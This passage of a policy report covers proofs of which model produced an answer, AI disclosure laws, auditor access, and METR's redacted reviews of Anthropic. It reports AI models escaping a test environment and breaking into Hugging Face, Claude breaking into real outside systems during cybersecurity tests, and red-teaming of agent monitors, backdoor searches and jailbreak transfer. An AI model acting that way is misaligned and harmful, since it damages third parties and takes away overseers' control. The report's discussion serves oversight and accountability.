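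The arithmetic has to be exact, so most of these systems avoid rounding differences by converting the model to integers first, which changes it slightly. In *Sable*, Solberg (2026) found that an integer version of Qwen2.5-32B agreed with the original on the most likely next token 86.3% of the time. It scored 81.8% on a test of general knowledge, compared with 83.2% for the original. A provider using such a proof has to serve the integer version, and safety test results for the original may not hold for it.

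Proving times have fallen quickly. The first row below comes from *Bits Under ZK-LLM* (2026), the second from *Towards Verifiable AI with Lightweight Cryptographic Proofs of Inference*, and the rest from Solberg or simple arithmetic on Solberg's figures. The hardware differs, so the times show only a rough trend:

| System | Model | What it processed | Proving time |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepProve | GPT-2 Large, under 1 billion weights | 16 tokens | 526 seconds on 32 processor threads |
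| zkLLM | Llama 2 7B | One run | 388 seconds |
| Sable | Qwen2.5-32B | 4,096 tokens | 92.5 seconds on one AI chip |
| FlashProve | Llama 4 Maverick, 400 billion weights | 24 passages of 1,024 tokens | About 220 seconds on one AI chip |

Sable proves which model generated a whole reply, including the random choice of words, for about 6 cents per request of 4,096 tokens. This takes 41 to 50 times the normal computing time. However, its proofs are not zero-knowledge, and about 20,000 of them would reveal a closed model's weights. For now, it suits open-weight models or auditors who are allowed to see the weights.

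Anthropic's *Progress on provable inference for large language models* (2026) introduced FlashProve, which hides the model's weights, on 2 November. Llama 4 Maverick uses only about 16 billion of its weights for each token, so proving its output takes less computation than its size suggests. By default, FlashProve proves only the most likely token after a passage. It can check every token of a stored reply against a looser standard, but it doesn't check random sampling, and a reply that the provider cut short would still pass. Pogorelec (2026), in *Anthropic open-sources FlashProve, its provable inference prototype for MoE models*, puts FlashProve's overhead at 70 to 95 times.

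A provider could save money by proving only some answers. At 72 times the normal cost, proving one answer in 100 would add about 72% to the cost of the computation being proved. The provider would have to commit to every answer before learning which ones to prove.

Song proposes FlashProve-Next, which lets the provider run its ordinary model instead of an integer version. The proof checks randomly chosen parts of the computation, allowing for rounding. With the default settings, just under half of the computation can be wrong without the proof detecting it. Lowering that limit to 10% takes 2,073 samples instead of 315 and about 6.6 times as much work. Even with a looser set of checks, proving one reply from a model with only 0.6 billion weights took 450 seconds on an AI chip.

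Commercial use is at an early stage. noze's *Zero-knowledge proofs over inference* reports that the start-up Attestable announced $20 million in funding in August 2026 and labels its speed measurements as alpha results. No large provider is known to attach such proofs to its everyday answers.

### What a valid proof leaves open

A proof can be valid for a model that contains a backdoor or readily helps with cyberattacks. The committed model may also be less capable than it looks. Song describes the Hollow-LLM attack, in which a provider commits to a nominally large model but fills much of it with zeros or simple patterns that take almost no computing. The proof still correctly shows that the answer came from the committed weights.

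The hash therefore needs to match a model that someone has evaluated. According to *AViD Workshop 2026*, a page from the research group FAR.AI, verifiable inference could show whether a running model is the one that third parties tested or a modified version. This requires evaluators to publish the hash of the exact version they tested. The provider would also have to commit to the system prompt, as Song's design allows.

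Proving which model wrote an answer doesn't show who else received the question. If Anthropic's account is right, such a proof would have exposed Moonshot, which showed users Claude's answers as Kimi's, but not Xiaomi, whose own model answered before the company replayed the conversations through Claude. Attested hardware can help if the customer encrypts the request for a machine whose software cannot send it elsewhere. But the legal-software company decrypts the contract before passing it on, so it could still copy the text.

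Someone also has to check the proof. An iPhone checks Apple's servers automatically, but the lawyer using the contract assistant would not verify a proof by hand. The legal-software company could have its servers check the proof. This would protect the company from a dishonest relay, but the lawyer would still have to trust the company. A program on the lawyer's computer could check the proof directly if the company passed on both the proof and everything the model received. Even then, a provider could give different customers different hashes for what it claims is the same model, though a public log like Apple's makes this easier to detect.

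## What the law requires developers and deployers to disclose

Companies can choose whether to offer the proofs described above, but they must comply with disclosure laws. By December 2026, the European Union, China and California all required developers to disclose some facts about their models. Under these laws, regulators receive the most information, other companies receive less, and users usually learn only that an AI is answering them.

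Under the EU's AI Act, a "provider" develops an AI model or system, or has one developed, and offers it under its own name. A "deployer" uses a system professionally. The legal-software company is therefore the provider of the contract assistant, and the lawyer's firm is its deployer. The developer of the underlying model is the provider of a "general-purpose AI model".

### Developers to regulators

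The European Commission's *Article 53* requires the developer of a general-purpose model to document how it trained and tested the model. Regulators can ask for these documents but must keep any trade secrets in them confidential. The main regulator is the AI Office, a unit of the Commission. The duty began on 2 August 2025, but developers of models on the market by then have until August 2027 to comply.

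A developer can show that it complies by following a voluntary code of practice, which the European Commission (2025) published in July 2025. The code's transparency chapter includes a standard form where the developer records the model's name and versions, evidence of its authenticity such as a hash, and the names of any models it modified to make this one. The regulator would learn the model's parent from a truthful form without running any of the lineage tests, and could then use those tests to check the developer's answer.

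The code's safety and security chapter covers only models with "systemic risk", which the Act presumes to include any model trained with more than 10²⁵ arithmetic operations. Developers of these models report their risk assessments to the AI Office. They must also protect the weights from at least insiders and non-state attackers, a standard close to RAND's SL3. The security commitment doesn't apply to a model less capable than one that anyone can download, since a thief would gain little by stealing it.

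Other governments ask for less detail or for different facts. Under California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, developers of the largest models must report critical safety incidents to the state's emergency office, normally within 15 days. China requires companies to register public AI services that could influence opinion and to pass a security assessment first. Its regulators can also ask where the training data came from.

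### Developers to the companies that build on their models

A company that plans to build a model into a product is entitled to a shorter list of facts. The European Commission's *Annex XII* sets out the minimum, including the release date, architecture, number of weights, licence, and the type and origin of the training data. The developer can withhold trade secrets.

A developer is exempt from both documentation duties if its model is available under a free and open-source licence and does not have systemic risk. The legal-software company could then inspect the weights of its base model but might get no explanation of how the developer made them.

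A second gap concerns modified models. According to guidelines that the Commission issued in July 2025, a company that modifies a general-purpose model normally becomes the provider of a new one only if the modification takes more than a third of the computing used to train the original. A common estimate of training computation is

C = 6ND

where N is the number of weights and D is the number of training tokens. Suppose the base model has 30 billion weights and its developer trained it on 15 trillion tokens, which gives C = 2.7 × 10²⁴. If a supplier fine-tunes it on 100 million tokens of contracts, that takes 1.8 × 10¹⁹ operations, or one part in 150,000. The supplier would have to train on more than 5 trillion tokens to pass the limit. It therefore appears that a supplier can lightly fine-tune an open model, rename it and sell it without owing its customers the documentation that would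 reveal the base.

The rules are stricter for whole systems than for models. The European Commission's *Guidelines on the implementation of the transparency obligations for certain AI systems* (2026) say that a company becomes the provider of a new system if it modifies someone else's generative AI system, for example with new training data, and puts it into service under its own name. The company then takes on the duties towards users described below.

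For "high-risk" systems, such as those that screen job applicants, the first provider must also help whoever takes over its role. Under the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2026), an amending law called the Digital Omnibus on AI, this help includes documentation, information about known failure modes and access for testing. The first provider is exempt if it clearly ruled out high-risk uses. The same law postponed the main high-risk rules, including this one, from August 2026 to 2 December 2027, or to August 2028 for AI in products such as medical devices.

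### Developers to the public

Every developer of a general-purpose model on the EU market must publish a summary of its training content, even if the model is open-source. The Commission's template for this summary has fields for the model the developer started from, if any, and for any general-purpose models that generated synthetic training data. If a company distilled Claude and sold the resulting model in Europe, it would have to mention Claude in its summary. This makes the summary the closest thing in European law to a public record of which models a developer built on or used to generate training data, although a supplier that only lightly fine-tunes a model doesn't have to publish one.

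California's AB 2013, also in force since January 2026, requires developers of public generative AI systems to post a summary of their training data. The law applies to the original developer and to companies that substantially modify a system. Both must say whether they used synthetic data, but they do not have to name the model that produced it.

SB 53 covers only models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations, about 37 times the number used to train the base model in the example above. A developer must publish a report on such a model's intended uses and restrictions before or when releasing it. A developer with annual revenue above $500 million must also summarise its assessment of catastrophic risks and publish a safety framework that covers, among other things, how it secures unreleased weights.

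New York's RAISE Act will require much the same from 1 January 2027. Cooley's *New York’s Frontier AI Law Gets a California Makeover* (2026) explains that the legislature replaced much of the act's original text with language from California's law. Developers may redact trade secrets and security details from their reports if they justify doing so and keep records, according to the law firm Wiley's *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models*.

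These reports describe a model at its release. Users can find the right report only if they already know which model they are using.

### Companies to users

Since 2 August 2026, Article 50 of the AI Act has required providers to design interactive systems so that they tell people they are dealing with an AI, unless this is obvious. People must get this notice by the start of their first interaction, according to the European Commission's *Transparency obligations under Article 50 of the AI Act*. Article 50 does not require the notice to name the model, its version or its developer.

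If the dating-app studio had offered its apps in the EU after that date, the Commission's guidelines would have covered much of what it did. Under them, a service that mixes AI and human replies must disclose which are AI-generated, unless a person has properly reviewed and sent them. The studio might have claimed this exemption for messages that some of its paid workers chose from model-written replies, but it could not have done so for the millions of messages Claude sent as an invented person.

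AI agents have to disclose more. According to the guidelines, an agent that books a table or negotiates a contract should reveal that it is an AI and whom it is acting for. These disclosures would not tell the restaurant which model was running the agent.

A separate rule requires providers to put machine-readable marks in AI-generated text, images, audio and video. Systems on the market before August had until 2 December 2026 to comply. The marks are meant to show that content came from an AI, but the Act does not require them to identify the model.

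### What data protection law adds

The EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) applies to information about identifiable people, such as the names and signatures in a contract. A controller, meaning a company that decides why and how to use such data, must tell those people about the data's recipients. Its privacy notice can name the recipients or list only categories, such as "AI service providers". But in January 2023 the EU's highest court ruled that a person who asks for access to their data is normally entitled to know the recipients' identities.

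In the contract example, the lawyer's firm is the controller. The legal-software company is a processor, which handles data on the firm's instructions, and the relay and host are further processors. A processor needs the controller's written permission to bring in another processor. If that permission is general, the processor must tell the controller in advance about any change of processors so that the controller can object. The firm can therefore find out which companies handle the contract if it asks and the processors comply.

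A firm's list of data recipients does not show which models it uses. On Amazon's Bedrock, for example, the developer of a closed model normally sees no prompts, so the list would include AWS but might not include the developer. A host that runs DeepSeek's open weights on its own machines has no reason to list DeepSeek. If a company on the list replaces a large model with a small one, the recipient stays the same and the GDPR requires no new notice.

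The GDPR is more useful when a company secretly forwards prompts to another developer, as Anthropic alleges Moonshot and DeepSeek did. If the company is a processor for a European business, it needs that business's permission. If it forwards the prompts to collect training data for itself, it becomes a controller for that purpose and needs its own legal basis. If it serves consumers directly, listing a vague category of recipients in its privacy notice might be enough at first, but it must name the other developer to anyone who asks for access to their data. Sending the data outside Europe requires further safeguards.

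These duties bind foreign companies that offer services to people in the EU. They would not protect a secret business plan that contained no personal data.

China's rules are stricter in some respects. Its Personal Information Protection Law generally requires a company to tell people the name and contact details of any foreign recipient and get their separate consent before sending their data abroad. China's 2023 rules on generative AI prohibit companies from illegally passing users' inputs to others. If Anthropic's account is right, the Chinese regulator investigating the two companies could rely on either rule.

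### The US government as a customer

Congress has not passed a general law requiring companies to disclose a model's origin, but it has restricted some of the AI that the government itself uses. The defence authorisation act for 2026 directs the Pentagon to keep DeepSeek's AI off its systems. A December 2025 memorandum from the White House budget office directs agencies that buy language models to request documents such as model cards.

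The two House committees that investigated Cursor, Airbnb and DoorDash want to go further and bar Chinese models from federal contract work, but their recommendation is not binding. A ban would also be hard to enforce without the provenance standard they recommend alongside it. Even a careful inventory can omit models. Constantin reports that DoorDash's count of 25 Chinese model families included only those that cost at least $5,000 to run. A rule with that threshold would miss a cheaper model that handled sensitive files.

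A bill that Senators Brian Schatz and Mark Warner introduced in September would create a permanent AI Safety Board in the Commerce Department and allow penalties of up to $250,000 per violation per day, according to Mills (2026), in *EU AI Act Enforcement Targets 30 AI Companies*.

### Whether users have a right to know the model

Two other rules come closer to giving users the model's name. California's SB 942, which a later law postponed to 2 August 2026, requires large generative AI services to embed hidden data in the images, video and audio they create, but not in text. This data must include the system's name and version number where technically feasible. In an April 2024 notice, China's internet regulator told companies to display the name and registration number of the model behind an AI app, in a prominent place or on the app's product page.

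| Rule | Who receives the information | What it reveals about the model |
|---|---|---|
| EU documentation duties | Regulators and companies that build on the model | Detailed facts about a named model |
| EU training-data summary | The public | The model's name and its declared parents and teachers |
| EU Article 50 notice | Users | Only that they are dealing with an AI |
| GDPR | People whose data a company handles | The companies that receive the data |
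| SB 53, and RAISE from 2027 | The public | Facts about a very large model at its release |
| SB 942 | Anyone who checks an image, video or recording | The system's name and version |
| China's 2024 notice | Users of public AI apps | The registered model's name, but not necessarily its version |

None of these laws gives an ordinary user the right to know which model and version answered a text question. The Chinese notice comes closest, but a name on a product page can stay the same through many versions, and it doesn't show whether the app sent a particular question elsewhere.

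The law protects users more against false claims than against nondisclosure. US law bans deceptive commercial practices, and EU law bans misleading consumers about a product's main characteristics. A reseller that advertised GPT-4o-mini and knowingly supplied a small Qwen model would have trouble defending itself under either law. But a company that advertises only "our AI" has made no claim about the model that could be false.

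A business customer can fill the gap by contract. The lawyer's firm could require the software company to name the model snapshot and every company that handles the firm's text, and to give notice before changing either. A large firm might get these terms, but a consumer who clicks "accept" can't negotiate.

### Enforcement so far

The AI Office gained the power to penalise developers of general-purpose models on 2 August 2026. It can demand documents, evaluate models, order changes and impose fines of up to 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. It sent its first formal requests for information to more than 30 companies on 24 August, according to Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*.

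Some requests concerned the safety of the most advanced models. Others concerned copyright and transparency, and went particularly to developers that had skipped voluntary talks with the AI Office or had not published training-data summaries, as *Bruselas manda sus primeras cartas del AI Act* (TIC's en la Web, 2026) explains. No fine against a model developer under these rules is publicly known.

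The AI Office may struggle to check the replies. Stan (2026), in *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team*, says the office's evaluation unit has 36 people, about one for each company that received a request. National authorities enforce most of the rules on telling users they are dealing with an AI, and many are behind schedule. By March 2026, seven months after the deadline, only eight member states had told the Commission which body would be their main contact, according to 高 (2026), in *欧盟AI监管进入“实质执法”阶段*.

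In July, OpenAI confirmed that two of its models had left a test environment and broken into the AI platform Hugging Face. 高 reports that Brando Benifei, who helped steer the AI Act through the European Parliament, complained that the EU had learned of the incident from a company blog post. When journalists asked the European Commission in September which versions of the models were available in the EU, it declined to say, according to *EU droht KI-Anbietern mit Modell-Rückruf* (Cornelißen, 2026).

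Data protection authorities acted earlier, in two cases that did not depend on which model had answered users. In January 2025, Italy's authority ordered DeepSeek to stop processing Italians' data after finding the company's answers about that data inadequate. In June 2025, Berlin's data protection commissioner reported DeepSeek's app to Apple and Google over transfers of user data to China.

The Midas Project, a campaign group, accused OpenAI in February 2026 of breaking California's SB 53 by releasing a coding model without safeguards that OpenAI's own framework required. OpenAI disputed this. Only California's attorney general can seek penalties under that part of the law, and New York's attorney general will have the same role under RAISE, which gives individuals no right to sue, according to IRMI, an insurance publisher.

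### What companies disclose in practice

The Foundation Model Transparency Index gives developers one point for each of 100 indicators they satisfy, covering matters such as training data, computing power, risks and how people use the model. *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (Wan, Klyman and colleagues, 2025), the latest edition, came out in December 2025 and assessed 13 companies. Seven submitted their own reports, and the researchers prepared reports on the other six from public information.

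The average score was 40, down from 58 in 2024. IBM scored 95, while xAI and Midjourney each scored 14. Companies disclosed least about training data, training computation, and how people used their models and the effects of that use. The drop in the average score overstates the decline in disclosure, because the researchers made several indicators harder and added four companies, including xAI and Midjourney. The index also counts what companies disclose without establishing that it is true.

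These scores are of little use for judging the contract assistant, because they apply to model developers and not to the deployers and relays between the developer and the user. The models they cover, such as Claude 4 and OpenAI's o3, have also since been replaced by newer ones. The scores predate SB 53, AB 2013 and the AI Office's enforcement powers, so the next edition should better show whether these laws have changed what companies publish. Partnership on AI's *2026 Transparency Report on Foundation Model Impacts* (2026) gives a reason for doubt, arguing that recent laws increasingly direct information to private channels. That description fits the AI Act fairly well, apart from the public training-data summaries it requires.

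### Objections to disclosure rules

Businesses object that disclosure is expensive, and lawmakers have partly agreed. In its amending law, the EU says compliance has been more burdensome than expected, largely because technical standards and national authorities were not ready on time. When New York's governor, Kathy Hochul, signed the first version of RAISE, she complained that it imposed broad duties "without adequate specificity", according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026).

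This objection is reasonable for long technical files, especially for small companies, but much weaker against a rule requiring services to name the model behind an answer. Many APIs already return a model ID with each response, so a deployer would mainly have to display it. A relay that switches hosts would need to pass the ID along, and someone would still have to check that it was correct.

Trade secrets are a more serious difficulty. In December 2025 xAI sued California over AB 2013, arguing that the law forces it to reveal valuable information about its training data and violates its right to free speech. A list of datasets could help a competitor. The name of a model that anyone can rent is less valuable, but a deployer may not want customers to know they could rent it themselves.

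Another objection is that nobody reads notices. In a 2018 study, Jonathan Obar and Anne Oeldorf-Hirsch asked 543 students to join a fictitious social network whose terms required them to hand over their first-born child. About 98% failed to notice. A model's name in a long privacy policy would probably go unnoticed too, but a short label beside the answer would be easier to see. The label would also help people who never read it, because only a few users need to notice a change and report it. Cursor's customers learned what Composer 2 was built on because one outside developer investigated it, which most of them would never have done.

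## Where secrecy and disclosure conflict, and who can be told what

Displaying a model's name does a deployer little harm, but other disclosures could help thieves, attackers or competitors. Companies often respond by sharing that information only with a smaller group, such as auditors. Everyone else then has to rely on that group's account.

### Auditing a model whose weights are secret

An auditor with black-box access can send a model inputs and read its outputs, much as a customer can. Casper, Ezell and colleagues (2024) argued in *Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits* that auditors need more. White-box access would let them examine the model's weights and the intermediate values it computes. "Outside-the-box" access would give them information about how the developer built the model, such as its training data, documentation and internal test results.

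One reason is that some faults are too rare to find by asking questions. Suppose a backdoor responds only to one string of three tokens. With a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens there are 10¹⁵ such strings, and an auditor who tried 1,000 a second would need over 30,000 years to try them all. An auditor with the weights can instead compute a gradient, g, which shows how small changes to the input at one position would affect the probability of the harmful answer. The effect of replacing one token with another is then roughly

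Δ ≈ (e_new − e_old) · g

where e_old and e_new are the lists of numbers that represent the two tokens inside the model. A single g gives an estimate for all 100,000 possible replacements at that position, so the auditor can try the most promising ones first. The estimate is crude and can miss a well-hidden trigger, but it is much better than guessing. With the weights, an auditor can also fine-tune the model to see what a thief could make it do.

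*From Transparency to Accountability and Back*, also from 2024, defends black-box access, the more limited kind, as the minimum for an informative audit. It points out that black-box access carries fewer risks than stronger access and shows how the system behaves in practice. The two papers are compatible, because the access an auditor needs depends on the claim being checked. A model's answers alone can show how often a contract assistant misreads termination clauses, but they can't support a claim that the model has no backdoor.

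Developers have since tried to give auditors more access without giving them a copy of the weights, in some cases by bringing them into the company. In October 2026, Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) announced "employee-like access" for staff of METR, a non-profit that evaluates leading AI models. Six METR employees now work in Anthropic's offices on company equipment, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026). METR's *Updates* also list two shorter visits in 2026, three weeks each at Anthropic and OpenAI, in which outsiders attacked the systems that monitor the company's own AI agents. Both found new vulnerabilities.

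A secure enclave lets an auditor test a model on protected hardware without seeing its weights or showing the developer the test questions, and it releases only the agreed results. OpenMined, a non-profit that develops privacy software, tried this with Anthropic and the UK AI Security Institute, using the small public model GPT-2 in place of a secret one. Enclaves suit fixed tests better than open-ended investigations, in which auditors choose their next step based on what they have learned. For open-ended work, a developer can give access in stages, starting with the API and a private report, then adding internal data and interviews.

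Auditors can also be hacked. METR (2026) disclosed that in March attackers stole one of its keys for using public models, and that in May attackers tried unsuccessfully to reach internal data through a part of its system it had exposed by mistake. METR believes the attackers got no sensitive information, but it called both incidents near-misses. An attack like the one in May would be far more dangerous if METR kept copies of companies' weights, which is a good reason to have auditors work on the developer's machines.

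A company preparing records for an auditor may find problems it had missed. In July 2026, after searching about 141,000 transcripts, Anthropic disclosed three incidents in which Claude broke into real outside systems during cybersecurity tests, because someone had mistakenly left the test environment connected to the internet. According to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026), staff assembling transcripts for METR in August noticed a set that the search had missed, which contained a fourth incident. Anthropic then scanned about 481 million transcripts and found no other incident as severe.

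### METR's reviews of Anthropic

METR has reviewed Anthropic's risk reports with access to text redacted from the public versions. For its *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025), METR saw drafts with and without the redactions and judged the redactions justified on balance. For a later report, on Claude Opus 4.6, METR (2026) saw five passages that Anthropic had removed from the public version.

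In early 2026, Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI let METR test internal models and read the models' reasoning. METR wrote a private report for each company, according to Backlist's *METR’s first Frontier Risk Report*. The companies decided which non-public evidence METR could publish, but had no editorial control. METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026) states that, apart from the exceptions it notes, the companies redacted nothing important to its conclusions.

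A company can also leave evidence out of a report without marking a redaction. Anthropic's February 2026 report on the risks of automating AI research summarised internal tests and a staff survey without publishing the underlying data. METR (2026) noted that it had not reviewed whether this omission was appropriate. It did publicly criticise the report for not adequately supporting its conclusion, partly because the survey was too small and its questions were not detailed enough.

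METR published two sets of findings on Anthropic's next report, from August 2026. Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) based *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* only on the internal version. Anthropic could veto their October review or redact any part of it, but removed nothing. The reviewers' best guess was that Anthropic was right to call the risk of catastrophe low, mainly because its models' abilities were limited. But examples missing from the public version led them to think Anthropic's monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested.

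The November assessment went much deeper, examining how much AI was speeding up Anthropic's own research. METR staff, equal to about two and a half full-time employees, worked at the company from 12 August to 29 October, according to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026). They held about fifteen interviews with Anthropic staff and studied internal data on test scores, computing, headcount and AI use. METR took no payment, but Anthropic gave it free use of its models for the work.

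In its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), METR concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025. Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative, saying that the confidential details could help competitors develop AI faster. METR had the right to disclose that Anthropic had redacted material and whether important findings depended on it. METR published a table of the important evidence it could and could not discuss, although some redactions were hard to describe without revealing what they covered.

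The number of redactions is therefore a poor measure of openness. Anthropic removed nothing from the October review, but it had shown those reviewers much less. A company could get a review with no redactions by keeping its most sensitive evidence from the reviewer.

### What readers can conclude from a redacted review

Readers of the November assessment can be fairly confident that they know METR's main conclusions about risk, because METR says it could share these freely, but they can't check most of the evidence behind those conclusions. The published evidence includes an index of test scores that has risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before. Other reasonable ways of analysing the scores give from 1.1 to 2.9 times, and including every developer's models gives 1.4. A reader with only these figures might reasonably expect a smaller speed-up than METR does.

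How much METR's judgement should change a reader's mind depends on how often METR would reach the same conclusion if it were false. Suppose a reader starts with a 50% belief that Anthropic's progress has roughly doubled, and thinks METR would report a doubling 80% of the time if it had happened and 20% of the time if it had not. METR's report should then raise the reader's belief to 80%. If the reader thought METR would wrongly report a doubling 40% of the time instead of 20%, the report should raise that belief only to 67%.

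METR's record is some help with these guesses, because METR has publicly contradicted Anthropic more than once. Its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), also from November, agreed that the catastrophic risk from Anthropic's July models was low, but said the models might already have crossed the company's early-warning threshold.

Redactions can also remove evidence that would change a reader's conclusions. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) compares the public and private versions of Anthropic's August report. Anthropic wrote in the public version that AI had sped up its research considerably, though the pace had not yet doubled. In the private version, it gave a central estimate just below two and added that "it seems plausible we do exceed this factor of 2 overall". METR calculated 1.97 from one of the company's indicators and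 suggested that "roughly two" would have been more informative. The public wording was defensible, but it made Anthropic sound more certain than it was.

Outsiders can still challenge METR's reasoning. METR guessed that AI caused about 80% of the acceleration. Tadepalli (2026), in *R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration*, argues that the share is below 50%. He uses a model in which progress is proportional to

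L^0.55 × C^0.45

where L is research labour, including AI's, and C is the computing power available for experiments. If AI doubled L and nothing else changed, progress would speed up by a factor of 2^0.55, or about 1.46. If Anthropic also doubled C, progress would double, and the extra computing would deserve some of the credit. Detailed figures on the company's computing would help settle the argument, but Anthropic counts such information as commercially sensitive.

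Gyges (2026) raises a more basic objection in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?*, arguing that METR can't hold Anthropic to account at all because it has too few staff, lacks independence and has only authority that Anthropic can revoke. METR acknowledges that some of its staff have strong social ties to employees of AI companies, and that it shares a research centre with some of them. Gyges points out that similar ties could disqualify an accountant from auditing a company.

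METR has publicly disagreed with Anthropic, which suggests that it provides at least some check on the company. It also recently raised about $71 million in funding commitments, so it is unlikely to need Anthropic's money. Gyges has a stronger argument about METR's authority. *Six évaluateurs indépendants s'installent chez Anthropic* (Boero, 2026) reports that Anthropic can't veto METR's conclusions under the new terms, but it can still require some redactions. METR also has no legal power to demand evidence if Anthropic stops cooperating. *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (Mowshowitz, 2026) supports a proposal for Congress to subpoena the company, which would not depend on its consent.

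Another remedy is to let a second evaluator examine the same evidence. If the reader in the example trusted both evaluators equally and the evaluators' errors were independent, a second report of a doubling would raise the reader's belief from 80% to 94%. Anthropic also works with the biosecurity group SecureBio and the consulting firm Accenture, but readers would gain this confidence only if one of them studied the same question independently.

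### Naming a product's base model

A customer who knows a contract assistant's base model can look up its known faults and react when someone finds a new one. An attacker can use the same information to choose jailbreaks, which usually work best on descendants of the model they were developed on.

This conflict is real but fairly small. Suppose an attacker has 20 good jailbreaks for each of ten popular open-weight models and doesn't know which model a product uses. The attacker would have to try up to 200 prompts instead of 20, which a program can do in minutes. The attacker might also be able to identify the base model, as an outside developer did with Cursor's Composer 2 within about a day. Most customers won't investigate, so the base model could stay secret from them for the life of the product.

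If a researcher announces a newly discovered flaw, such as a backdoor, in a popular base model, attackers can immediately try it on every product that names that model. Security researchers usually report flaws in ordinary software to its makers first and publish later, often after 90 days. The same practice would work for models if the researcher or the base model's developer could reach the companies that built on the model. Keeping the flaw secret for a few months would protect customers better than keeping the base model's name secret permanently.

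### Keeping users' text to catch misuse

A single request often doesn't reveal what its sender is doing. The dating-app studio's system prompt looked like an ordinary role-play prompt, and Anthropic uncovered the fraud by comparing conversations across many accounts. To make such comparisons, a company has to keep users' text for some time and let software or staff read it.

This can reveal a lot. Anthropic's September 2026 misuse report describes an espionage operation that the company links to Russia. Anthropic identified more than 20 organisations the operators had targeted and one operator's online name, which it is unlikely to have learned from account details alone. It could also describe what Kimi's users had uploaded.

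Longer storage makes patterns easier to find. Suppose an attacker sends a suspicious request once every ten days on average, at random times, and an investigator needs three of them to recognise the operation. If the company's stored records contain m such requests on average, the chance that they contain at least three is

P = 1 − e⁻ᵐ (1 + m + m²/2)

The chance is about 3% with 7 days of records (where m is 0.7), 58% with 30 days and 99% with 90 days. In one of Anthropic's real cases, a criminal used a stolen AI key to attack other organisations for about three weeks. A service that kept requests for only a week would have lost the first two weeks of evidence by the time the attacks ended.

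Stored text can leak, and a court can demand it. In May 2025, a US court hearing *The New York Times*' copyright case ordered OpenAI to preserve ChatGPT conversations, including ones that users had deleted. Lawyers have a duty to protect their clients' secrets, so they have good reason to want a service that stores nothing. On Amazon's Bedrock, they may have to choose an older Claude model to get one.

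Companies can reduce the conflict by having software screen requests as they arrive and keeping only those it flags. They can also record each time an employee reads a customer's text, so that an auditor can look for abuse of that access. If they kept hashes of system prompts instead of the text, they could link accounts that use exactly the same prompt, but changing one word changes the hash. A looser fingerprint would still match after small edits, but it would reveal more about the text.

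None of this fully replaces stored text, because investigators sometimes learn what to look for only months later. The fourth incident that Anthropic found in August had happened in January. The transcripts came from the company's own tests, so keeping them put no customer's secrets at risk. Companies could keep such internal records for years while deleting most customers' text within weeks. If a customer such as the lawyer's firm proved its identity and kept its own logs for investigating abuse, it could get a service that stores nothing.

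### Sharing training records

Detailed training records that help regulators trace a fault can also help competitors avoid expensive experiments. Training techniques have improved so quickly that a company could cut its training costs by about half by learning eight months' worth of a rival's techniques. Anthropic gave this kind of reason for redacting METR's evidence.

Much of what a regulator routinely needs is of limited use to competitors. A developer reveals little about how to train efficiently by naming the base model and the models that generated its training data, or by stating that it removed instructions for making weapons. The exact data mixture and the results of failed experiments are more valuable to competitors, and a regulator may need them only after something has gone wrong.

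A developer can use a Merkle tree to commit to the complete record when it releases a model, then show a regulator only the relevant parts after an accident. Developers could also publish efficient training methods after two or three years, when competitors would have less use for them, but waiting would not make instructions for making a biological weapon safe to publish.

### Conflicts that are only apparent

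Some disclosures are less dangerous than they sound. Publishing a hash of the weights doesn't reveal them, and naming the model version and host that answered a request doesn't help anyone copy the model. In some cases, providers can also use cryptographic proofs or attested hardware to prove which model they are running while keeping its weights secret, if they are willing to commit the resources.

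A company can sometimes discuss a risk without naming its source. The contents list of Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) refers to one model only as "Model 2", so readers can follow the argument without learning the model's name. Similarly, a company can tell users that a system prompt exists without showing it. The conflict is harder to avoid when even a description would reveal the secret, as with some of METR's redacted evidence.

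### Who should receive which facts

The following allocation would give each audience most of what it needs. The cells give reasons where secrecy and disclosure pull in different directions:

| Fact | Public | User | Deployer | Auditor | Regulator |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Origin | Names of the base and teacher models, but not the full recipe, which would help rivals | The same names, in the product's documentation | The same names, plus early warning of new flaws so it can fix them before attackers learn of them | Full records, read at the developer's offices to limit leaks | A confidential summary, with full records for an investigation |
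| Weights | A hash, unless the developer releases the weights, since nobody can recall a copy | A hash | A hash, or a protected copy if it runs the model itself | Access on the developer's machines, because black-box tests miss some faults | Tests through an auditor, because another copy is another target for thieves |
| System prompt | Full text for the largest consumer assistants, because it can influence millions of people | Any instruction that works against the user's interests, even if the rest is a trade secret | Full text, which it normally wrote | Full text, including text that software adds later | Full text on request, because published versions can be incomplete |
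| Served version | The models a service may use | The name beside each answer, even after a safety switch, though this tells attackers that a request failed | The model and host for each request | Logs, with users' text removed where possible | Logs for an investigation, because they may expose users |
| Data recipients | A current list of companies | Names before the user sends anything, even if this reveals a supplier | Names, with notice of changes | Contracts and records of data transfers | The same records on request |

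The user's right to see certain parts of the system prompt would be the hardest to enforce. The deployer would decide which instructions work against the user's interests, and it would have a reason to decide that none do. An auditor could read the full prompt and check that decision. A large company could afford such an audit, but some makers of small apps might not.

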